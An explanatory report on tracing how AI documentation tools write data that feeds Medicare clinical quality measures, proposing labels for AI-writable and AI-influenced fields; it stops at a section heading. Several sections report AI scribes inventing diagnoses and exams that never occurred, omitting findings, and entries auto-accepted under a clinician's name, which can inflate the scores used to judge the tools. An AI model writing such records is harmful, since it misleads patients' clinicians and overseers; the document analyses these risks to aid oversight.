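# Tracing lineage from AI-writable health record fields to electronic clinical quality measures

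## How an entry in the patient record becomes a quality score

An electronic clinical quality measure (eCQM) is a score of how well a hospital or clinician cares for patients. Software computes it from data in electronic health records (EHRs), where clinicians keep patients' charts. The federal Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) collects these scores, publishes some of them and ties part of its payments to them. People used to enter most of the data that the measures use, and laboratory systems and monitors sent in much of the rest. AI documentation tools now draft or enter some of the data too. To interpret a score after adopting such a tool, a hospital has to trace each recorded fact from its entry in the chart to its use in the score, and find out which of those facts the tool can affect.

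### From the chart to the score

When a clinician adds type 2 diabetes to a patient's problem list, the EHR stores a code with dates and a status. The code comes from a standard vocabulary such as SNOMED CT, which gives every clinical concept its own identifier. Measure logic generally reads structured fields like these, so a diagnosis that appears only in the text of the visit note usually does not count.

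The coded diagnosis is a data element, a kind of recorded fact that a measure reads. Measures define data elements more narrowly than everyday speech does. For example, the eCQI Resource Center's *Glossary*, on the federal website for electronic quality measurement, lists "Medication, Active" and "Medication, Administered" as separate types. A drug on a patient's list and a dose that a nurse gave are therefore different data elements, even if the drug code is the same. Staff usually record them on different screens, and a tool that can write to one may have no access to the other.

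Diabetes has many codes. To recognize all of them, the measure uses a value set, a published list of codes that count as the same concept. The National Library of Medicine hosts the official lists. If the clinician or a tool picks a code outside the list, the measure does not count the patient as having diabetes.

Software then extracts the coded entries for everyone who received care in the measurement period, usually a calendar year. Some organizations calculate inside the EHR, while others copy the data to a warehouse first. Either way, a calculation engine runs the measure's logic on each patient. Measure developers write that logic in Clinical Quality Language (CQL), which people can read, and a translator turns it into a form the engine can execute. The engine sorts the patients into groups, counts each group and produces a report. The hospital or clinician sends the report to CMS,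 which may publish the result or use it to set payments.

Regulators and developers test this chain. Cypress, the official testing tool for certified health software, generates synthetic patients and checks whether an EHR captures, calculates and reports their data correctly. Developers also compare the output of a measure's formal logic with a manual computation from the same test database. Both tests show whether the calculation is right given the entries, but not whether a real patient's entry is true, which the *Glossary* treats separately as "data element validity". If a tool enters a wrong diagnosis, the score will be wrong even though the calculation is correct.

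### Measure populations and the rate

The logic sorts patients into groups called measure populations. The initial population is everyone the measure might apply to. In CMS's example of a diabetes measure, it consists of adults aged 18 to 75 with at least one qualifying visit and a diabetes diagnosis during the measurement period. The denominator is all or part of that group. The numerator contains the patients who received the care in question or reached the desired outcome.

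Denominator exclusions and denominator exceptions also reduce the denominator, but at different points in the calculation. The logic applies exclusions before it evaluates the care. The *Glossary* gives the example of a foot exam measure that excludes patients with bilateral lower-extremity amputations. Exceptions apply only when a patient does not meet the numerator criteria, and they require a medical, patient or system reason. A patient who had a valid reason to skip the exam but got it anyway counts in the numerator.

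For a proportion measure, the most familiar kind, the score is:

rate = numerator / (denominator − exclusions − exceptions)

Suppose a clinic has 200 patients in the denominator of a foot-exam measure. Fifteen meet an exclusion, which leaves 185. Of these, 120 have a recorded exam. Five of the other 65 have a documented exception. The rate is 120 / (200 − 15 − 5) = 120/180, or 66.7 percent.

Suppose the clinic starts at 120/180, or 66.7 percent, and installs a documentation tool without performing any more foot exams. If the tool records exams for 9 patients whose charts would otherwise have shown none, the rate rises to 129/180, or 71.7 percent. If it instead records a valid exception for 9 patients who had not met the measure, they leave the denominator and the rate rises to 120/171, or 70.2 percent. The tool can also lower the rate if, for example, it adds diabetes diagnoses that bring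 10 more patients into the denominator and only 5 of them have a recorded exam. The rate then falls to 125/190, or 65.8 percent. Tracing only the numerator's data elements would miss the last two effects, which change the denominator.

Some quality scores depend on documentation much more than others. *Fiscal Year 2027 Medicare Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), a summary by HFMA, an association of health care finance managers, describes an Advance Care Planning eCQM that CMS has just adopted for hospitals. The denominator is every patient aged 18 or over discharged from an inpatient stay, with no exclusions. A patient enters the numerator if the EHR holds an advance care planning document, such as a living will or the designation of a health care proxy, or if it documents a discussion that led to a recorded decision. Commenters asked CMS to count only goals that staff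 had created or revised during the current admission. CMS declined, reasoning that earlier planning may remain applicable. Because the numerator depends almost entirely on documentation, a tool that turns a bedside conversation into a recorded decision could raise the score substantially, and the increase would quite possibly be justified.

An emergency department measure that HFMA also describes looks much less exposed because most of its inputs are timestamps. It counts visits in which the patient waited more than an hour for a treatment room, left without an evaluation, waited more than four hours for a bed after the decision to admit, or stayed more than eight hours in total. However, CMS scores each department by its distance from the average for departments with similar patient volume, so a hospital's score depends partly on how other hospitals keep their records.

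A sepsis measure now being tested is a ratio rather than a proportion. It divides a hospital's observed deaths by the deaths a statistical model predicted for its patients, counting discharges to hospice as deaths in both figures. The model uses age, sex, other illnesses, vital signs and laboratory values. If a documentation tool records more of the patients' other illnesses, the predicted deaths can go up and the ratio down, even though the same number of people die. Readers cannot tell from the ratio alone whether the old prediction was too low because the charts were incomplete or the new one is too high.

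### Two data models

Before measure logic can refer to "a diabetes diagnosis", a data model has to define which code, dates and status a diagnosis record contains. Two such models are now in use.

The older one is the Quality Data Model (QDM). It describes each clinical fact by its category (one of 22, such as medication or procedure), the context in which it arose, and attributes such as a result or a period of time. Healthcare Innovation's *CMS' Roadmap for Switching to FHIR-Based Digital Quality Measures* (2026) reports on a January 2026 webinar where Joel Andress, who leads digital quality measurement at CMS, explained the model's limits. He said that CMS's measures use the QDM for little besides quality reporting, and that it ties them closely to EHR data.

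The newer model is FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the health-data standards body HL7. FHIR represents health data as typed records called resources and lets systems exchange them over web interfaces. A diagnosis becomes a Condition resource, and a laboratory result becomes an Observation. Hospitals, insurers and app developers already use FHIR for purposes other than quality scores, which appeals to CMS because the same data can serve several uses. CMS is moving toward a broader class of measures that it calls digital quality measures (dQMs). These may also draw on data from medical devices and patients' apps, which would give a hospital more entry points to trace.

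General-purpose FHIR is too loose for measurement, so HL7 publishes profiles, sets of rules that narrow a resource for a particular use. US Core sets the baseline for exchanging data in the United States. QI-Core (Quality Improvement Core) builds on US Core, adding what measures and clinical decision support need, and follows the QDM's concepts closely enough to help measures move from that older model. HL7 also has a draft guide called US Quality Core in ballot, which means members are voting and commenting on it. CMS has not yet explained publicly how it would divide the work between the two guides. The *Glossary* defines QI-Core but has no entry for US Quality Core, and Andress called QI-Core the foundational guide for representing clinical data. For now it seems sensible to map a measure to its QI-Core profiles and note the version, because a change of guide could alter field names or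 requirements.

Measures still use CQL after the move to FHIR. The eCQI Resource Center's *CMS Transiton from the eCQM approach to a FHIR-based dQM Approach* (2026), a short illustrated guide, shows the diabetes population described above written in CQL twice, once for the QDM and once for QI-Core. Both versions identify the same kind of patient, but their logic reaches the data by different routes, which a lineage map has to record.

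The report formats change as well. A QRDA I file contains one patient's data for a measure, while a QRDA III file contains only totals for a group. The FHIR resource MeasureReport contains a measure's result for either one patient or a group.

| Part of the chain | Current eCQMs | FHIR-based measures |
|---|---|---|
| Data model | QDM | FHIR with QI-Core profiles |
| Logic | CQL | CQL |
| Format of the measure itself | HQMF, an HL7 document format | FHIR, under HL7's Quality Measure guide |
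| Report on one patient | QRDA I | Individual MeasureReport |
| Report on a group | QRDA III | Summary MeasureReport |

Andress said that conversion "preserves existing measure intent" but warned of updated logic and new data requirements. A hospital should probably not assume that a converted measure reads exactly the same fields as its predecessor.

### What depends on the scores

Two Medicare programs collect eCQMs on inpatient care from hospitals. The Hospital Inpatient Quality Reporting Program collects many kinds of quality data. The Medicare Promoting Interoperability Program rewards the use of certified EHR software, and its eCQM requirements follow the first program's. Hospitals that fail either program lose part of the annual increase in Medicare's inpatient payment rates, which is 2.3 percent for fiscal year 2027. According to HFMA, the reduction is 0.8 percentage points for failing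 the quality reporting program and 2.4 for failing the EHR program. A hospital that fails both loses 3.2 points, so its rates fall by 0.9 percent.

These penalties apply to hospitals that do not report or do not meet the programs' other requirements. A hospital that properly submits a low score, such as a rate of 40 percent, still keeps the full increase. It may also choose some of the eCQMs it submits.

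Medicare's Hospital Value-Based Purchasing Program withholds 2 percent of hospitals' base operating payments and redistributes the money according to performance, about $1.9 billion among 2,448 hospitals in fiscal year 2027. The death rates that CMS revised for this program in its latest rule come from insurance claims, which reflect the chart only indirectly. CMS has asked the public whether to add the emergency department eCQM to the program, and many commenters objected, partly because hospitals do not control all the causes of long waits. A review committee backed the sepsis measure for the reporting program with 81 percent of votes, but only 57 percent supported it for value-based purchasing, which was short of consensus. The link between a hospital's eCQM scores and its Medicare payments is therefore still weak, although CMS is considering a stronger one.

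Public reporting puts more immediate pressure on hospitals. Under the new hospital rule, described in CMS's fact sheet *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026), eCQMs that track harm to inpatients become mandatory after two years of reporting, beginning with the fiscal year 2030 payment decision. CMS will publish results from the first mandatory year in a data catalog. From the second year, results will appear on Care Compare, Medicare's website for choosing a hospital, and count toward its star ratings.

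Medicare's Merit-based Incentive Payment System (MIPS) combines a clinician's quality results with other performance measures into a total score. Medicare then raises or lowers the clinician's later payments depending on whether that total is above or below a threshold. The threshold stays at 75 points through the 2028 performance period, which governs payments in 2030, according to the American Academy of Sleep Medicine. Quality results also affect accountable care organizations, groups of providers that keep a share of the savings when they hold Medicare's costs below a target. In 2024, 75 percent of the 476 organizations in the Medicare Shared Savings Program earned such payments, totaling $4.1 billion, according to CMS.

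### Where the move to FHIR stands in December 2026

CMS has published draft FHIR versions of its measures, but hospitals will report their 2027 eCQM data in the old format. During the fiscal year 2026 rulemaking, the agency had already asked for comment on a timeline for FHIR-based reporting, according to a speaker in a Quality Reporting Center briefing. Early in 2026 it released draft packages for 17 hospital inpatient measures, 4 hospital outpatient measures and 49 clinician measures. CMS's *Now Open* (2026), which invited comments until February 25, says that the agency "explores the transition" and that the drafts might change with final rules.

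The practical documents for 2027 followed in the spring and continue the existing system. In May, CMS posted the eCQM specifications for 2027 reporting. CMS's *Now Available* (2026) notes that a measure becomes eligible for a program only after the agency has finalized it through rulemaking for that program. The draft QRDA I guide for 2027 is based on the same HL7 standard as earlier guides, according to the eCQI Resource Center's *Now Accepting Public Comments through March 25, 2026* (2026), and hospitals must follow the finished guide when they submit their 2027 data.

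The hospital payment rule of July 31, 2026 did not change that course. CMS's fact sheet lists two new eCQMs (Advance Care Planning and one on blood clots after surgery), three removals and several new reporting duties, but no requirement to report quality measures in FHIR. The sepsis measure is FHIR-based, but CMS only asked for comments on its possible use. FHIR appears elsewhere in the rule, in standards that ONC (2026), the federal office for health information technology, adopted for prior authorization (an insurer's approval before treatment) and for data exchange between insurers and providers.

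CMS announced the physician payment rule on November 4. Traditional MIPS will end after the 2030 performance period, two years later than CMS had proposed. Clinicians have until then to move to either sets of measures for particular specialties or conditions, or an advanced payment model. From 2027, they must report at least one "Core Measure" for their specialty. The rule also simplifies EHR reporting requirements for accountable care organizations. CMS gave no date for FHIR-based measures in the quality changes it announced with the rule.

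The rules for certified software favor FHIR more strongly. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a final rule that the Federal Register scheduled for October 28, removes many older certification criteria that do not use FHIR and lists quality reporting as a use that future FHIR interfaces should support. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which develops many quality measures, had objected that the proposed version was inconsistent. ONC wanted to drop requirements for one older document format because they held back FHIR, but would still have required software to produce QRDA files. ONC also wants future interfaces to go "beyond read-only interactions", which would give outside software, including AI tools, a standard way to write to the chart.

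A hospital starting a map today therefore needs the QDM names and the QRDA route for the data it will submit for 2027. Adding a column for the QI-Core equivalents would save work later, if everyone treats that column as provisional.

### Lineage, provenance and the problem of a tool that writes its own inputs

Lineage is the path data takes through systems and transformations, from entry to result. Provenance is the record of who or what created or changed the data, when, and from what source. The lineage of the diabetes diagnosis runs from the problem list through a warehouse table and a CQL definition to the initial population of a measure. Its provenance might be that an AI tool proposed the diagnosis on March 3 from a recording of the visit, and that a physician accepted it two minutes later.

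A hospital's analysts may know which field feeds the measure but not who filled it in for a given patient. Or the EHR's logs may show every accepted AI suggestion, while nobody has worked out which of those fields a measure reads. The QDM lets a measure specify who performed an action, such as the person or organization that carried out a procedure, but this doesn't identify who or what wrote the entry.

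Both kinds of knowledge matter because hospitals may judge AI tools by the same scores that the tools help to produce. Suppose the clinic in the foot-exam example installs a documentation tool, its rate rises from 66.7 to 71.7 percent over the next year, and the vendor presents this as better care. Clinicians may have done more foot exams, perhaps because they spent less time typing. They may have done the same number while the tool recorded exams that used to go unrecorded, which would mean that the old score was too low and care has not changed. Or the tool may have recorded exams that never took place. The rate is 129/180 in all three cases, so the measure cannot distinguish between them.

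A score can rise because a tool records care that previously went undocumented. This is useful because it makes both the records and the measure more accurate, but it is not evidence that patients are better off. When a tool can write the inputs to the score used to judge it, the score can rise without any improvement in care, even if nobody intends it. The extent to which this can happen in a particular hospital depends first on which fields its tools can write to and what a clinician has to do before an entry counts.

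## How AI tools write to the patient record

The most common AI documentation tools are ambient scribes, which record a clinician's conversation with a patient and draft a note from it. Because measures rarely use the text of notes, a scribe that only drafted notes would have little direct effect on a score. Current products also fill in nursing assessments, suggest diagnosis codes and prepare orders. The steps a clinician must take before this output enters the chart vary by field.

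### Draft notes

Epic, whose EHR many large American hospital systems use, released its own scribe, AI Charting, in February 2026. Epic says the tool drafts visit notes and suggests orders from the conversation. Seven organizations had started using it by then, according to TechTarget's *Epic's AI Charting goes live*.

When the clinician signs, the EHR stores the draft, with any edits, as the visit note. FHIR represents the note as a DocumentReference, a resource that points to a document and gives its type, date and author, in this case the clinician. A calculation engine can use this to check that a note of a certain type exists, but the note's contents affect a score only if a person or program later turns them into codes. A physician may see "type 2 diabetes" in the drafted assessment and add the diagnosis to the problem list. A hospital coder may assign billing codes from the note after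 discharge, or a program may extract them. The new entry carries the name of the person who made it or of a system account, and usually nothing in it points to the AI scribe that drafted the text.

Text can also arrive by copying. Microsoft's scribe, Dragon Copilot, writes narrative nursing notes in its own app, and the *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses quick start guide* tells nurses to review a note and then copy it into the EHR. *Policy brief* (Dai, Kvedar and Polsky, 2025) lists a scribe from the physician network Doximity that is free to American doctors and does not connect directly to any EHR. *The Regional Implementation of an Electronic Health Record–Integrated Ambient Scribe* (Cresswell, Rose and colleagues, 2026), based on interviews with 45 people around a pilot of an integrated scribe in England, found that many clinicians were already using unconnected tools informally and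 pasting the output into the record. Pasted text looks much like typed text once it is in the chart. A hospital that starts its inventory from purchase contracts will miss these informal tools, and would do better to ask clinicians what they use.

### Flowsheet values

Nurses chart most measurements and assessments in flowsheets, grids with a row for each item and a column for each time. Every row is a structured field, so the output of a tool that fills flowsheets is much closer to a measure's inputs than the output of one that drafts notes. Dragon Copilot fills flowsheets inside Rover, Epic's mobile app for nurses. Microsoft's *Overview of the Dragon Copilot experience for nurses* lists vital signs, pain, fluid intake and output, restraints, blood administration and wounds among the supported flowsheets. Some hospitals may also have templates for screenings, admission and discharge.

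The nurse starts a recording and speaks observations aloud. When the recording stops, the AI tool goes through the conversation and enters draft values in the matching flowsheet rows, whatever order the nurse spoke in. Some hospitals let the tool take values from the patient's answers; at others, the nurse must repeat those answers aloud. The nurse reviews the draft values, corrects any errors and files them. In FHIR, a filed blood pressure of 138 over 84 becomes an Observation. A charted action, such as removing a drain, may become a Procedure, depending on how the EHR maps its flowsheet rows. Either entry normally includes the name of the nurse who filed it.

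Until an AI value is filed, the flowsheet marks it as unvalidated, and the nurse can open the words it came from. According to Microsoft's guide, that display disappears on filing. Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* (2025) states that filed values "behave like any other flowsheet value" and refers auditors to the EHR vendor for a way to show a value's source. The EHR may therefore still hold the source information, but an analyst who receives only the values will not have it. The transcript is a poor substitute because only the nurse who made the recording can open it, and in Epic's software it remains available for 48 hours.

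Microsoft's *Model and coach review of AI-generated output*, a guide for staff who train their peers, warns that nurses must correct the date and time before they begin editing, because they cannot do so afterwards. If a nurse dictates a 10:05 reading at 10:40 and doesn't correct the time, the value is right but its recorded time may fall outside the window that a measure allows.

### Suggested codes and orders

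Abridge, a scribe company, advertises that its software shows ICD-10 diagnosis codes during the visit, calculates the billing level and sends its output to diagnosis lists and billing workflows in the hospital's EHR. The software also shows codes for Hierarchical Condition Categories (HCCs), groups of diagnoses that raise Medicare's payments to private insurers for sicker members. For inpatients, it prompts physicians for more specific documentation during the stay instead of after discharge.

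An accepted code becomes a Condition with the clinician as its recorder. US Core has separate profiles for visit diagnoses and problem-list entries, and a measure may use both or only one. A hospital therefore needs to know which list its tool writes to, and whether the physician must accept each code or only sign the visit.

Order drafting varies between vendors. Abridge's *Product Pulse* describes draft medication orders that appear in the EHR after the visit, already matched to the organization's order lists. The company has since added laboratory tests, imaging, referrals, procedures and immunizations. The version of Dragon Copilot covered in Microsoft's user guide captures spoken instructions as free-text descriptions for the clinician to review. Someone still has to turn each description into a coded order, and may pick the wrong order.

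Most orders for tests, imaging and referrals become ServiceRequests, and drug orders become MedicationRequests. Both name the clinician as requester. An order shows only that someone asked for the service. If a measure counts a laboratory result, an AI-drafted order makes the result more likely to exist, but the laboratory still supplies the value. The result is therefore AI-influenced (dependent on an AI output) rather than AI-writable (open to a tool's changes). A measure that counts referrals, however, uses the order itself.

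### Entries that nobody reviews

The vendors' guides leave the last step to a clinician. But Dai and colleagues advise health systems to disable "auto-accept" and require active review of diagnoses and billing elements, which suggests that some configurations accept suggestions automatically. An entry made that way would most plausibly be a Condition. It might bear the name of a system account or of the clinician who saw the patient. The clinician's name would be more misleading, because the chart would show a human author who may never have looked at the entry.

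Tools that do not listen to visits can also add data. If a chatbot asks patients about smoking or mood before an appointment, their answers could become a QuestionnaireResponse, FHIR's record of a completed form, and the EHR might copy a score from it into an Observation. Software that merges records from other hospitals could add a Condition with an outside date and author, even though an AI tool decided the diagnosis was not a duplicate. Before switching on either kind of tool, a hospital should find out which fields it fills and whether anyone has to confirm the entries.

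The resources below are the usual destinations, but each EHR has its own mapping.

| How the output enters | Example | Field | FHIR resource | Name on the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician signs a draft | Epic AI Charting | Visit note | DocumentReference | Signing clinician |
| Clinician pastes text | Doximity Scribe | Visit note | DocumentReference | Signing clinician |
| Nurse files draft values | Dragon Copilot in Epic Rover | Flowsheet row | Observation, sometimes Procedure | Filing nurse |
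| Clinician accepts a code | Abridge coding software | Visit diagnosis | Condition | Accepting clinician |
| Clinician accepts a coded order | Abridge order drafts | Test, imaging or referral order | ServiceRequest | Ordering clinician |
| Person codes a free-text order | Dragon Copilot orders | Order description, then the order | ServiceRequest | Ordering clinician |
| Software accepts a suggestion | Coding tool with auto-accept on | Usually a diagnosis | Condition | Clinician or system account |

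### Changes in diagnoses and billing

Vendors and their customers report that clinicians record more diagnoses after they start using an AI scribe. Dai and colleagues cite a 2024 study at Texas Oncology in which documented diagnoses rose from 3.0 to 4.1 per visit. They also cite figures that Abridge published for Riverside Health in Virginia, where HCC diagnoses per visit rose by 14 percent and physicians' billed work by 11 percent. The Riverside figures come from the health system and its vendor, so they are better evidence that coding can change than of how much it changes elsewhere. Dai and colleagues add that more diagnoses do not necessarily mean false coding, since busy clinicians often leave out long-standing conditions.

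The best-controlled billing study found a smaller effect. *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity* (Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.2 million outpatient visits to 1,565 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco, of whom 698 adopted a scribe. It compared the change in adopters' billing after adoption with the change among nonadopters over the same period, measured in relative value units, which Medicare uses to price physicians' services. Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit and 1.81 more per week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. Part of the weekly increase came from seeing more patients, about 0.8 extra visits a week. Insurers did not deny more claims, but this is weak evidence of accuracy, because insurers often have little besides the documentation to judge a claim by.

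A randomized trial by Afshar and colleagues also points to a change in coding. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine* (Wolfe and Welsh, 2026) reports that 66 practitioners began using Abridge at staggered, randomly assigned times over 24 weeks, and that compliance with ICD-10 billing requirements improved across more than 71,000 notes. Better compliance makes a diagnosis easier to bill for but does not establish that the patient has the disease.

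Diagnosis codes can also become less common. *Psychiatric Documentation and Management in Primary Care With Artificial Intelligence Scribe Use* (Castro, McCoy and colleagues, 2026) compared 20,302 annual primary care visits at two Massachusetts health systems. The study matched about 5,000 visits that used an AI scribe with equal numbers from each of three groups: visits with a human scribe, visits with no scribe in the same period, and visits before the AI scribes arrived. A language model rated the psychiatric symptoms in each note from 0 to 10 in six domains, and the AI-scribed notes scored highest in all six. Note length does not explain the higher scores, since the notes by human scribes were longer and scored lower.

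Yet only 9 percent of the AI-scribed visits had a depression code, compared with 12 percent of both human-scribed and unscribed visits in the same period. Scores on a standard depression questionnaire were nearly identical across the groups, and antidepressant prescriptions and referrals did not differ significantly. After adjustment for patients' characteristics, the odds of any depression-related action (a code, a new antidepressant or a referral) were 17 percent lower with an AI scribe than with none.

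Castro and colleagues suggest that automation may make clinicians less active. Clinicians may also feel that a full note makes a separate code unnecessary. The groups also differed, as 17 percent of the AI-scribe patients had a depression code from the previous two years, compared with 20 percent of the patients in the other two groups from that period. Physicians were not randomly assigned to scribes. Still, this study comes closest to examining a measure's inputs, and its result casts doubt on the assumption that richer notes mean more complete codes. A depression measure that starts from a diagnosis code could lose patients from its denominator even as the notes describe their symptoms more fully.

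### Omissions and invented content

At the University of California, Davis, 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes in July and August 2024 and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (2026) reports that omissions were the most frequent error, occurring in 18 percent of the rated drafts. Invented content appeared in 11.5 percent, and misattributed or wrongly included remarks in 9.3 percent. In 19 drafts (5.3 percent), a physician judged that an error could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft stated incorrectly that the patient had diabetes, and another gave a history of osteoporosis with no evidence for it.

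Those drafts are more than two years old, and newer models probably make fewer such errors. Estimates also depend heavily on what counts as an error. *Beyond human ears* (Topaz, Peltonen and Zhang, 2025) puts reported rates of invented content at around 1 to 3 percent, but notes that some studies count only factual inaccuracies while others also count omissions. It also describes AI tools documenting physical examinations that never took place. An invented foot exam would falsely raise the score in the earlier example if the tool or a clinician turned that sentence into a structured entry.

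*Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 30 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine, conducted in January and February 2026. All of them used Abridge, most of them frequently. They described drafts that turned a passing keyword into a separate diagnosis, split one condition into several, or presented a suspected disease as confirmed. One draft attributed a spouse's transplant history to the patient. If a clinician codes from the draft, errors like these add patients to denominators and exclusions.

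The reported omissions could instead lower scores. Drafts captured advance care planning inconsistently, which could reduce a hospital's score on the new Advance Care Planning eCQM. Drafts also tended to leave out negative screening histories. A measure of whether patients were screened usually counts those patients whatever the result, so a tool that mentions only positive findings can leave completed screenings uncounted.

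At least one clinician was already editing with a quality score in mind. A specialist told Guo and colleagues that they added details about how sick patients were so that the hospital's expected death rate would be "appropriate" when reviewers compared it with the observed rate. The sepsis measure now being tested uses the same kind of comparison.

### How thoroughly clinicians check drafts

A signature shows that a clinician accepted responsibility for a note, but it is weak evidence of how much of the text the clinician wrote or checked. Editing habits vary widely. At Davis, the vendor's figures for 960 notes show that physicians changed a median of 9 percent of the words and left 143 notes (14.9 percent) unedited. One physician changed an average of 1.9 percent of the words and another 69.3 percent. *Navigating Collective Bargaining Barriers to the Implementation of AI Scribe Technology*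 reports that clinicians in a 2025 pilot covering 5,403 AI-scribed visits kept a median of 86 percent of the AI text, with individuals ranging from 20 to 93 percent. Clinicians in a study by Harvey and colleagues (2026) said that 84 percent of notes needed changes to less than a quarter of the content.

Other data show heavier editing. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) compares 62,811 draft note sections with the final versions. Clinicians deleted 216,199 sentences and added 165,939, about 3.4 and 2.6 per section. In a separate analysis of 207 clinicians, *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) classes 175 as moderate editors and 28 as heavy editors. The other four accepted every section unchanged. A hospital-wide average would hide those four, but if they see many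 patients, their unedited drafts could account for a noticeable part of a measure's data.

The content of a clinician's edit matters more than its length, because deleting one word can turn "no diabetes" into "diabetes". Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, coded 713 edits in 200 notes by 73 clinicians. Forty percent involved tests, procedures or orders, 27.3 percent medications and 25.9 percent diagnoses, while changes of style were rare. Clinicians therefore do correct the kinds of facts that measures depend on. But the sample contained only edited notes, so the study cannot show how often errors went uncorrected.

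Few edits may mean that the draft was good or that the reader was careless, and the percentages don't show which. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, reports that checking notes made with older speech-recognition software cut the share with clinically significant errors from 63.6 to 7.8 percent. The same paper warns that omissions are harder to catch, since the reader has to notice something that is not on the page. Vendors have an interest in keeping review short. Microsoft tells its peer trainers to present it as "a quick step, not extra work".

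Most of this evidence concerns prose. For structured fields, the largest dataset comes from Spain, where the Quirónsalud hospital network built a scribe that fills in consultation forms. *Real-world evaluation of an ambient AI scribe in Spanish outpatient care* (Alcázar-Peral, Álvaro-de la Parra and colleagues, 2026) compared the AI's entries with the physician-validated versions across 2.34 million visits. It measured agreement by converting each pair of texts to vectors and calculating their similarity, but where a field offered a list of options, any disagreement scored zero. Monthly agreement stayed between 87.4 and 89.2 percent. Internal medicine had the lowest agreement of any specialty, at 84.7 percent.

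High agreement between drafts and approved entries could result from accurate drafts or from physicians approving everything. The paper states that the entries were not compared with an independent record of what happened. A hospital tracing its measures would learn more from checking a small sample of filed values against recordings than from comparing millions of drafts with their approved copies.

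### What is missing for quality measures

No published study appears to have measured how AI documentation tools change eCQM rates. Ekstrom (2026), in *Beyond Time Saved*, examined six peer-reviewed evaluations of AI scribes in routine use and found that they concentrated on documentation time, after-hours work and clinician satisfaction. *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System* argues that invented or missing details in notes could affect quality dashboards. This is plausible, but the article does not measure it.

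The billing results cannot fill this gap, because billing and quality measurement count different things. Suppose a clinic has 200 patients with diabetes on their problem lists, and a new tool gets physicians to record diabetes at every visit instead of every third one. Diagnoses per visit rise, and revenue may rise too, but the diabetes measure counts each patient once, so its denominator stays at 200. Now suppose the tool adds no codes for those patients but finds 10 others whose diabetes nobody had coded. Diagnoses per visit barely change, but the denominator grows by 5 percent.

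## AI-writable, AI-influenced and independent data elements

Once a hospital knows which fields its AI tools write to, it can label each data element of a measure as AI-writable, AI-influenced or independent. The labels need exact definitions, because two analysts who rely on the everyday sense of "influenced" could label the same element differently.

### Definitions on a graph

The definitions represent how a score is produced as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. Each node is a data element or a process, such as a scribe drafting a value, a nurse filing it, a laboratory testing blood or a query computing a rate. An arrow from one node to another means that the first is used to produce the second. A path is a series of connected arrows, followed in the direction they point.

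Some processes pass on what they receive. They approve it, copy it, convert its format or calculate something from it. Others bring in new information, as when a laboratory analyzes a sample or a physician examines a foot. The labels depend on this difference:

- A data element is AI-writable if a path leads to it from an AI tool and every step on the way only approves, copies, converts or calculates. The tool can then create or change the stored value, with or without a person's approval.
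- A data element is AI-influenced if AI cannot write it but its value or existence depends on an AI output. A path leads to it from an AI tool, but some step on the way brings in new information or a person's own judgment.
- A data element is independent if there is no known path from an AI output to its value or to its being recorded.

The last label is provisional because its definition includes the word "known". If an analyst learns that nurses have been pasting text from an unapproved AI scribe, some elements labeled independent will need a new label. Independent elements can also be inaccurate, since people and devices make mistakes without AI.

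The graph covers only data and the processes that record, move or compute it, so the patient's body is not a node. If an AI tool suggests a drug, the physician prescribes it and the patient's blood pressure falls, the lower reading is an effect of the treatment, and the graph has no arrow from the suggestion to the reading. Without this limit, any AI tool that improved patients' health would appear to interfere with how their health is measured.

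### How calculated elements get their labels

Many of the values in a measure are derived elements, which software calculates from other elements. If the labels run from independent (lowest) through AI-influenced to AI-writable (highest), a derived element takes the highest label among its inputs:

label of derived element = max(label of input 1, ..., label of input n)

The inputs include any condition that decides whether the calculation runs or which records enter it. If a hypertension diagnosis determines whether a patient's readings count, the diagnosis is an input to the result, even though the readings do not contain it. *SPA* (2026), a design for securing AI agents, similarly combines the labels of all the data that a step uses with the label of the "control context", the conditions under which the step runs.

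Blood pressure is a small example. In the eCQI Resource Center's *Controlling High Blood Pressure*, the specification of a CMS measure, a patient with hypertension meets the numerator if the most recent reading is below 140/90 (systolic/diastolic). If a day has several readings, the measure uses the lowest systolic and the lowest diastolic figure, according to guidance quoted in ONC's *CMS 165*, a help-desk exchange. The graph below has five nodes, and its arrows include the nurse's filing step and the calculations.

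| Node | Arrows from | Label | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI scribe | None shown | (AI tool) | |
| Clinic reading, drafted by the scribe and filed by a nurse | AI scribe | AI-writable | 144/86 |
| Reading sent by an automatic monitor | None shown | Independent | 138/92 |
| Blood pressure for the day | Both readings | AI-writable | 138/86 |
| Controlled? | Blood pressure for the day | AI-writable | Yes |

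Neither reading is below 140/90, but the lowest systolic and lowest diastolic values from the two readings, taken together, are. If the nurse actually said 96 and the scribe drafted 86, the correct result for the day is 138/92 and the patient does not meet the measure. That error would change the outcome even though the monitor's reading was right, so an independent input cannot lower the result's label.

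The rule applies only to calculated elements. A laboratory uses an order but does not calculate the result from it, so an AI-writable order leads to an AI-influenced result. A clinician's approval does not change an element's label. *SPA* is similarly strict with an isolated language model that has no tools. The model's output keeps the combined label of its inputs, so nobody can use the model to make untrusted content look trustworthy. Unlike such relabeling, a nurse's review can correct a value, but clinicians' checking varies so much that clicking "file" is poor grounds for calling the value independent.

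One AI tool's output can also be another's input. For example, an AI scribe may draft a note, and a coding model may then use that note to propose a diagnosis. The diagnosis is AI-writable regardless of which tool introduces an error, so the map should name both. HL7's *AI Transparency on FHIR*, a guide to labeling AI's role in health data, does not settle how to record such a series of models.

### What a tool could write and what it did write

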